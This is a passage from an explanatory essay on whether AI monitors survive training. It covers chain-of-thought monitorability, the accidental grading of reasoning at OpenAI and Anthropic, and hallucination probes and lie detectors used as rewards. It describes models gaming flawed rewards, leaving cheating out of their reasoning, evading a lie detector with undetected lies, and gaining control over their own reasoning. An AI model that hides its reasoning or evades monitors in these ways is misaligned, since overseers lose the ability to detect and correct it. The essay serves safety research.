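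Multiplying the rates keeps a useless monitor from looking good when cheating is rare. If 5 attempts in 100 are cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time but scores 0. A monitor that flags attempts at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5.

OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Monitoring the reasoning also worked much better than monitoring only the actions and outputs. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls the drawbacks of such a switch a "monitorability tax".

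OpenAI had reasons to fear that reinforcement learning would damage monitorability even if nobody graded the reasoning. A limit on length encourages a model to write down less of its reasoning. A model may also earn rewards more easily if it avoids lines of thought that tend to end in a penalized answer. But in two of OpenAI's large training runs, the monitorability score rose at first and then changed little. This is encouraging, but two runs are few, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones might turn out differently.

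### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models it used as graders in training had been able to read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. Their scores fed into the reward. OpenAI found the problem by building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, which responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

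For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI had two reasons to think this did little harm. Graders that saw the reasoning gave about the same scores as graders that did not, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

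Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have added, because it rules out a large and easily measured effect. The remaining concern is about effects that the two measurements could miss.

Suppose that in one affected trajectory in a thousand, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for itself, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The reward would then be lowered in 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning this goal and otherwise reason as before.

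The monitorability score would barely move. Suppose the tests contain 1,000 cases of misbehaviour and the monitor catches 800, including one it catches only because the model mentions its goal. If that mention disappears, the true positive rate falls from 0.800 to 0.799. With a true negative rate of 0.9, the score falls from 0.720 to 0.719, too little to notice. If no test would have prompted the model to mention its goal, the score wouldn't change at all. The acceptance thresholds for essay graders could miss a few writers who pad their essays heavily in the same way.

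The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough to exclude this either. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If such small differences in wording change 3% of the verdicts, which Redwood Research thinks is plausible, the comparison wouldn't reveal a 1% change caused by access to the reasoning.

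That 1% could still be a lot of training. The review's guess for the whole run is ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If so, 1.5% of the run is 150 billion tokens, and 1% of that is 1.5 billion. Almost all published research on how quickly training damages monitorability may have used less. This calculation assumes that weak pressure on many trajectories has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer. That assumption follows from a simplified theory of training, and Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it, but AI companies probably know much more about whether it holds.

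OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning, and all but one did so on more samples than the accident had. The grading didn't substantially change the features of reasoning that OpenAI measured, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those features, but thinks a habit of occasionally admitting to a bad goal might disappear much faster, and would like OpenAI to test such admissions directly.

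The review estimates about a 3% chance that the accident taught the models to suppress such admissions. Even if it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, so a monitor would remain useful for detecting such attempts. But OpenAI would lose early evidence that a model has bad goals. The suppression could also spread to new models, because companies train them partly on text from old ones.

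All of this depends on trusting OpenAI, which did not publish the size of its training run or the evidence for some of its assurances. According to the review itself, the case would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting only favorable evidence.

### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

A larger share of Anthropic's training was exposed. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

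Exposing the reasoning to a grader doesn't always affect the reward. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same reward regardless of the reasoning. But in some cases the reward came from preference models, which score how good a response is, and the reasoning could well have influenced those scores. So the 8% exposure at Anthropic could have created more or less pressure than the 1.5% at OpenAI, depending on how often the reasoning changed the reward.

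Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. This may be a sign of better control over the reasoning, but the comparison doesn't show that the error caused it. Mythos Preview differed from the earlier models in many other ways, and the error had also affected some of those models.

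In a more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its exact choice of words. The test can't detect information that the model leaves out altogether. Anthropic argues that such omissions are of limited use to the model, because it must then do that reasoning inside the network, without the long chains of steps that written reasoning allows. This argument applies more to elaborate hidden plans than to simple cheats.

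Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes. The chance that at least one of the 100 comes from an affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%, though the inspector would still need to know what to look for. The same inspection would catch an error that affects 0.01% of samples only about 1% of the time.

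A better check, also from Redwood Research, is to change only the reasoning in a sample of trajectories and see whether the reward changes. A developer could run this automatically on far more than 100 cases. It would also show how strongly the grader reacts to the reasoning, while a simple inspection shows only that the grader had access to it. Higgins and Heilman's test of how easily a grader can be gamed works similarly.

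### Training on answers alone

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that reasoning may not be safe even when no grader sees it. Training against a monitor that sees only the output can still teach a model to leave bad behaviour out of its reasoning. This can happen in two ways.

Generalization is one way that training only on a model's answers could affect its reasoning. The same network writes both, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too.

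The other comes from the way training assigns credit. Each piece of text a model writes depends on what it has already written, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely. Training then reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 100 attempts and mentions it in the reasoning of 50. Of those 50 attempts, 40 also reveal the shortcut in the answer and lose the reward, which leaves 10 rewarded. Of the 50 that don't mention it in the reasoning, only 20 reveal it in the answer, which leaves 30 rewarded. Three-quarters of the rewarded attempts then have reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut, although the monitor never read the reasoning.

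A developer could limit the generalization by using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer, and could fix the credit problem by applying the penalty for a bad answer only to the answer's text. Protecting the reasoning doesn't have to make a model less capable. The paper tested two mitigations for these problems and reports a "Pareto improvement" over regular training, meaning that the model became easier to monitor or better at its task without getting worse on the other measure.

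Redwood Research suspects that such indirect effects matter more at Anthropic than the accidents do. It has the impression that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, because they don't clearly separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer itself. Training that cleans up the answers would then also clean up some of the thinking. Redwood Research doesn't support this informed guess with a measurement.

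Reasoning can become uninformative even without a monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to compare two responses that people had rated equally good, but gave a higher reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. The third asked for code that passed all the tests but rewarded code that passed some and failed others.

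By the end of training, the models gave the rewarded but wrong kind of answer 87% of the time on average. The monitor, which saw the instructions and the reasoning but not the answer, flagged only 18% of these cases. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but the answer could be three times too long.

The average monitorability score was 0.13 or 0.17, depending on the version of the score. Both are worse than a coin flip would get, but they understate how useful the monitor was. A monitor that catches 18% of the cheating and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.18, yet each of its flags is solid evidence of cheating, unlike a flag based on a coin flip.

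These tasks make it unusually easy for a model to leave the reward out of its reasoning, because it doesn't need a plan to write a longer answer or to favour Gemini. The result applies best to simple biases that a model can pick up from a flawed reward, and less well to cheating that takes several steps to work out.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They had a language model study attempts with high and low rewards and write down its guess at what the reward favoured, then added this description to the instructions during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, again depending on the score. The models kept pursuing the flawed reward, but now they wrote about it openly, saying for example that they needed "to produce buggy solution". This makes the remedy worthwhile for a developer who wants to find and repair the reward.

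It may also be possible to repair damaged reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become less informative and trained them further in a way that strengthened the statistical link between reasoning and output. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability. Such training also puts pressure on the reasoning, so I would want to check the results with monitors that had no influence on the training.

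### Control over the reasoning

A model that couldn't control what it writes while thinking would have trouble hiding anything there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in 2026 that models largely lack this control. The researchers gave 13 models ordinary test questions with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

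Larger models did somewhat better, and models that reasoned for longer did worse. Reinforcement learning seemed to reduce compliance, which fell by more than a factor of ten in one small open model during training. When the researchers told models that someone was monitoring their reasoning, compliance rose only slightly.

But a model that can't hide something on request may still learn to hide it in training. To follow an instruction, the model has to change how it reasons on the spot, while training only has to reward the attempts that happen to leave it out, as in OpenAI's penalty experiment. OpenAI says that low controllability doesn't guarantee high monitorability, because direct pressure on the reasoning could still do damage.

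The lack of control is also partly superficial. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, began their reasoning with "Okay" more than 98% of the time, even when this broke the instruction. Banning "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word raised average compliance from 8% to 25% for Qwen and from 3% to 23% for OLMo. Adding an example of compliant reasoning raised it further, to 49% and 37%. The paper cites other work in which a small amount of extra training had a similar effect.

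These gains came mostly from instructions to add something or change the style, such as numbering each sentence or writing in capitals. When the researchers wrote the first words of the reasoning for the model, it improved less at leaving out a particular word, which is closer to what a cheating model would have to do. Across twelve models, those that were good at leaving things out tended to be worse at the other tasks. An average over all the instructions could so hide a change in the ability that matters most for monitoring, and Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting that ability separately.

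OpenAI's reassuring result did not hold for long. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares three OpenAI models on reasoning of similar length, 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating between capital and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning.

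Astra's monitorability also fell, mostly because it wrote shorter reasoning that often left out information the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when both models reasoned at length. The gap remained on a test of medical questions in which the patient offers an opinion. That opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning supported them on grounds that appeared independent of the opinion.

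Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning. Astra's ability to solve tasks without writing any reasoning increased at the same time, which suggests that a model that depends less on written reasoning can control it more easily. If so, monitorability could decline as models improve, even at a company that never lets a grader see the reasoning.

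Other companies have not reported the same jump. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic found a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1, and that Google found none for Gemini 4 Argon once it allowed for the length of the reasoning. These comparisons are rough, since each company mostly runs its own tests and outsiders can't easily repeat them. Davies and Bearman propose that every developer disclose five things, including how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor and how much the reasoning reveals beyond what the actions already show. Each has appeared in at least one company's reports, but none of the three companies discloses all five. They also note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline it had reported, so bad publicity alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

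## Can a hallucination monitor serve as a training signal?

A model can satisfy a reasoning monitor by leaving its cheating out of its reasoning. A hallucination monitor checks factual claims, so a model can satisfy it by becoming more accurate, but also by making fewer or vaguer claims or refusing to answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that used hallucination monitors as rewards produced both real improvement and evasion.

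### Why models guess

Ordinary scoring encourages hallucination even without a monitor. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models inevitably get some facts wrong when the facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after its first stage of training.

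Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each worth one point. It can answer 60 correctly and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Its expected score is 60 + 12 = 72 if it guesses and 60 if it answers "I don't know" to those 40. If each wrong answer loses a point, the 28 wrong answers expected from guessing lower that score to 72 − 28 = 44, while answering "I don't know" still earns 60.

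Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the test's instructions. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point when t is 50% and nine points when t is 90%.

A developer can also make refusal too attractive. KnowRL, a training method from 2026, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering beats declining when

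2p − (1 − p) > 1

which means that p must be above two-thirds. A small model rarely has that much chance on hard trivia. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce KnowRL and found that the model ended up refusing to answer whenever they used the published learning rate or skipped a preparatory stage of training. The version that KnowRL's developers released declined most questions on a trivia test called SimpleQA. Its score still rose from 2.0 to 5.7, because the metric left refusals out of the calculation.

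### What the monitors read

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date, citation and similar detail as supported or not. Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict these labels. For each token, the probe calculates

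p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at that token, taken from near the end of the network, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored 0.87 at telling invented details from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. A version that also adjusted the network slightly reached 0.90.

The probe adds almost no computation, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system missed about a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged. A probe trained on these labels will learn some of the same mistakes. The probe also focuses on specific details, so a model might avoid being flagged by writing "in the early 2000s" instead of "in 2002".

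Fact-checking systems such as FActScore and VeriScore split a finished answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each, and use a language model to check whether the evidence supports the claim. The usual score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total. An answer whose only claim is correct therefore scores as well as one with 50 claims that are all correct, and is much easier to write. True claims also count when they are irrelevant to the question.

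The third kind of monitor measures the model's own uncertainty. One such measure, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If five of ten answers give 1912 as the year of an event, three give 1913 and two give 1915, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten give 1915, the entropy is zero, even if the right year is 1912. A model could therefore pass this monitor by always giving the same wrong answer or always refusing. Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long answers, and it scored 0.71, well below their probe.

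The words a model uses to express doubt are an even weaker guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 75% of their wrong answers without any hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge carries some information, but hedging scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding models for hedging could remove even that information, since a model can easily add "probably" to every sentence.

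### Fact-checkers as rewards

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that a model rewarded for precision learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well led to another shortcut. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

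The researchers therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μR

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. The first term is nearly the same as precision, and the second rewards detail, though each extra claim adds less than the one before. R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise, which should discourage digressions. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and quality.

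On six sets of questions, precision rose by an average of 23 percentage points, and the answers contained 23% more supported claims. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time. However, the researchers trained the model on a faster version of VeriScore and then measured factual accuracy with VeriScore itself, so the evaluation would miss most of the errors that the reward missed.

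Amatya and colleagues got much less from the method. On biography questions like Meta's, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the average number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used only a tenth of Meta's training, so this doesn't refute the published result. But they also found that 36% of the trained model's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question, as the Leon Wildes answer did.

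When five factuality methods were each applied to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, none was significantly better than the untrained model, apart from two results on long answers. Removing irrelevant claims from the evaluation lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. The choice of evidence source or language-model judge changed the results more than any training method did.

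One of the five methods, FLAME, ranks possible answers to factual questions by their precision and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that it made biographies more accurate, but they found its answers less useful. A judge preferred its answers to a conventionally trained model's only 38% of the time, while FLAME's developers had reported 51%.

Another method, FAITH, uses semantic entropy to estimate whether the model knows an answer, and bases the reward partly on that estimate. When asked for long answers, the trained model often gave one word. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 25 points. The cause was probably the rest of the training setup, not semantic entropy. The training examples had very short answers, and the reward accepted any reply that formed part of the correct answer, so one word could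 be enough.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a stricter reward. An answer earns 1 if retrieved sources support everything in it and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for admitting ignorance. This stops a model from hiding one false claim among many true ones, but it puts even more pressure on the model to write short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and an answer with 50 claims only 8%. A KL penalty limits this pressure by keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

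### Goodfire's probes

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B using probes instead of a fact-checker (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026, *Features as Rewards*). One probe found factual claims in the model's answers, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and their grades became the reward.

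The researchers tried to prevent several shortcuts. A language model also scored each retraction or correction for clarity and relevance, and the reward multiplied these scores by the probe's grade, so garbled text that the probe graded highly would still receive little reward. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so another term in the reward pushed the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not affect the reward.

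Goodfire reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of that came from monitoring the model's answers and inserting corrections as it wrote. The trained model on its own hallucinated only 10% less. Inserting corrections added 35 points because the model then made fewer errors in the rest of the answer, and another 13 by fixing the errors themselves. To reach 58%, the system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%.

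The loss of useful content was small. On its own, the trained model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With the inserted corrections, the average fell to 59.1. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, and in a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The reward probably helped limit the loss, because it graded only how the model handled flagged claims, so leaving claims out of the original answer earned no reward.

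The probes that set the reward were also as good at choosing successful corrections when they read the trained model's activations as when they read the frozen copy's. The separate detection probes caught 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers, and 85% of their flags were correct. But the detection probes never set the reward, so their accuracy is weaker evidence that the model had not learned to evade a monitor.

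Gemini, with web search, judged whether claims and corrections were true, and it had also supplied the labels for training the probes. If Gemini tends to label a certain kind of falsehood as true, the probes may have learned the same error, and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the judgments by hand, but an evaluation with different judges and sources would be more convincing.

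The method's low cost is a good reason to want it to work. Goodfire spent about $3,800 calculating rewards over the first 300 steps of training, and estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

However, an accurate probe does not always make a good reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), describes a probe that could identify correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a very small model. When they added the same probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

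### When a lie detector produced honesty

A lying model could give a better answer, which may not be true of a hallucinating model. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a case in which lying could be rewarded. They built 65,000 examples, each with a user's question about information the model has, a truthful reply, and a false one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

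The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They labelled the rest as if human judges preferred a convincing lie to the truth but rejected any lie the detector caught. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. These values determined how often each reply won a comparison, and the model learned from the results.

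Two training methods gave very different outcomes. GRPO has the model write its own replies, scores them with a reward model trained on the comparisons, and reinforces the best. DPO trains the model directly on the fixed pairs of replies, so it has little chance to try others. GPT-4o judged how often the trained models lied. The table shows three of the runs.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in labelling | Share of the trained model's replies that were lies |
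|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose steeply once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. This threshold is surprisingly high, because if the detector caught each lie with the same probability q, a lie would earn an average of 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q points, which is more than the truth earns only when q is below one-third. But a detector misses some wordings more often than others, and a model that tries many can find and use the ones that get through. The detector's average on ordinary lies is therefore a poor predictor of how many of this model's lies it will catch.

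The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. At the weakest setting, every reply began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and continued with a vague phrase about the topic. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

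The deceptive models evaded the detector used in training almost every time. The detector often still gave their replies higher suspicion scores than honest ones, but the scores fell below the threshold. A lower threshold could have caught many of these replies, though it would also have caused more false alarms. A developer would need independent evidence of lying to know that the threshold had become too high.

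This experiment also qualifies Goodfire's argument for using a frozen copy. Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations when they tested the trained models, and it still missed the lies. Freezing the copy stops a model from fooling the probe by changing its own activations, but the model can still learn wording that the probe classifies as honest when the frozen copy reads it.

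### Should a monitor ever set rewards?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues for a flat prohibition in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), a response to OpenAI's experiment with penalties on reasoning. He says developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on the techniques they use to find that out. Developers use those techniques to discover misbehaviour, and training against them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same argument in 2022, writing that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

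The rule would forbid Goodfire's probes but allow Meta's fact-checker, because a fact-checker reads only the answer. The rule allows the fact-checker even though it was the one that led to digressions on immigration law, because the rule is meant to preserve the developer's ability to see what a model is doing. A model that games a fact-checker gives bad answers, but the developer may still be able to detect the gaming from the model's activations.

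Mowshowitz also shares OpenAI's worry that fixing only the bugs a monitor finds creates indirect pressure. Applied strictly, this concern would make it hard to use a monitor for anything during training. Mowshowitz acknowledges that such pressure is very difficult to avoid.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of its experiment, argues for careful use. It says that the model's behaviour was much easier to change than its internal representations, and cites the probes' continued accuracy after training as evidence. A supporter of the prohibition could reply that 360 steps is a short test. Mowshowitz describes a model that first responds to a penalty by behaving better and learns to fool the monitor only under more pressure, and a longer run might have reached that stage. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could change their result.

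Some evidence also counts against the prohibition, because keeping a probe out of the reward does not guarantee that it will keep working. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning could damage deception probes without any penalty from a probe. On a task that rewarded cheating, the accuracy of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, although a new probe trained on that task still detected the cheating perfectly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could similarly choose to keep its deception out of its written reasoning, even if nobody had trained on that reasoning.

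The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. In OpenAI's penalty experiment, an honest solution was sometimes very hard to find, and an undetected cheat earned the same reward. A model that is unsure of a fact can always answer honestly by saying so. If the reward gives reasonable credit for that answer, honesty is easier to learn than evasion. Cundy and Gleave's model could also have told the truth at any time, but their labels rewarded a successful lie more.

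Losing a hallucination probe is also less serious than losing a probe for hidden intentions. A developer can still have people check a sample of the claims against sources, whereas there may be nothing to check a probe for hidden intentions against. The case for the prohibition is therefore much stronger for deception probes and reasoning monitors than for hallucination probes. Training on one kind of probe might still damage another, though. Goodfire's test of its own reward probes can't rule that out, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

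Cundy and Gleave recommend four precautions when a lie detector influences training. The detector should catch more than 90% of lies, the training method should leave little room for experimenting, a strong penalty should keep the model close to a trusted honest one, and a held-out monitor should check the result. They are unsure whether this would work for much larger models. Detectors tend to improve as models grow, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use methods that encourage experimenting, with increasingly weak penalties for moving away from the original model.

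## Where does the comparison between essay writers and trained models hold?

Two of Cundy and Gleave's precautions resemble what ETS did on the GRE. Limiting the model's room to experiment is like never showing test takers e-rater's score for their exam essays, and holding one monitor out of training is like keeping that score out of the grade. The more closely the parts of the two systems correspond, the more a developer can learn from ETS's experience.

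### Part by part

The test-preparation business around the Pearson Test of English resembles a model in training more closely than a single student does. One student tries few essays and gets few scores, while the business spreads the templates that seem to work, even if nobody understands the scoring engine. Reinforcement learning also makes whatever earned a high score more common, and the model doesn't need to intend any deception. But a student who pads exam essays can still write plainly afterwards, whereas training changes the model itself. Small models that learned not to mention their cheating on some tasks also didn't mention it on tasks they had never seen.

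Developers choose and test both essay features and monitors on text whose writers were not adapting to them, which is a weakness in both. A hallucination monitor is more like an essay feature than a reasoning monitor is, because it estimates part of what makes an answer good. A reasoning monitor looks for misconduct in text that isn't the finished product. Its closest equivalent in essay testing is a record of how the student typed the essay.

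An added monitor works like an advisory as long as it only filters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for choosing the best of many answers. A predictor learns to reproduce the grader's internal features on typical answers, and the method subtracts points from answers that look unusual. With this deduction, quality kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while ordinary selection eventually made the answers worse. E-rater had no such check when it gave BABEL's essays credit for rare words. If the added monitor's verdict enters the reward, the monitor no longer works like an advisory, because the model can then learn to avoid that flag too.

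The check score corresponds well to a held-out monitor, although ETS's version still let through a small part of the advantage from gaming. A held-out monitor can lose its independence in a less obvious way if a developer uses it to choose which model to release. If the developer saves ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags from the monitor, that low number is weaker evidence than it looks.

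The two cases differ more in how disagreements are resolved. When two scores for a GRE essay disagree, another human reads it. A developer whose monitors disagree about a chain of thought may have no better reader to consult, and will then need hidden tests or other evidence of what the model did.

### Measuring optimization pressure

Researchers often measure pressure by how far it moves a writer from ordinary behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the quantity that a KL penalty limits:

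KL = average of ln(q / p)

Here p is the probability that the writer would ordinarily produce a text, q is the probability under pressure, and the average is over texts written under pressure. The unit is the nat, and one nat means that these texts are typically about 2.7 times as likely under pressure as they ordinarily are.

Suppose a student writes n drafts and hands in the one that the grader scores highest. Rank every draft the student might write from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. An ordinary draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the best of n has a probability density of n × uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The average of ln u for that draft is −1/n, so

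KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of four drafts gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from ordinary writing, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 nats. The chosen essay is typically 1.9 times as likely to come from picking among four drafts as from ordinary writing, and about 370 times as likely with 1,000 drafts.

Many researchers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. If a writer can produce only two texts, one good and one bad, with equal odds, choosing the best draft moves the writer at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts there are. The formula should be nearly exact for whole essays, since hardly anyone would write the same draft twice.

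Models in training get far more scores than students do. Yan and Hewitt ran their three tasks for 120, 250 and 800 steps. If each step used 16 questions with 8 attempts at each, a model received between 15,360 and 102,400 scores, depending on the task. Perelman lists 39 scores that the practice site gave to BABEL essays, and a pupil at Bridgeway Academy gets three scores per quiz. Picking the best of 15,360 drafts would shift the distribution of a model's output by a KL divergence of 8.6 nats, and picking the best of 102,400 would shift it by 10.5. Training also changes the model itself at each step, and the next step starts from the changed model.

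But nats are a bad way to compare the student with the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more nats than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn there against using nats to compare different methods. Memorization also makes the comparison unreliable. If each word of a 200-word template had on average a one in 20 chance of coming next in ordinary writing, a student who recites it has moved about 600 nats (200 × ln 20) from ordinary writing, perhaps without ever seeing a score. The limit for n drafts applies only to a student who chooses among ordinary drafts.

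Comparing the number of scores is fairer. Yan and Hewitt's small runs received roughly 400 to 2,600 times as many scores as the BABEL team's published tests. Nobody knows how many scores a whole coaching industry receives.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured what such pressure does to quality. They studied reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans and labelled the comparisons that trained smaller ones. The researchers then optimized answers against a small model and tracked the large model's score as the measure of true quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

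best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

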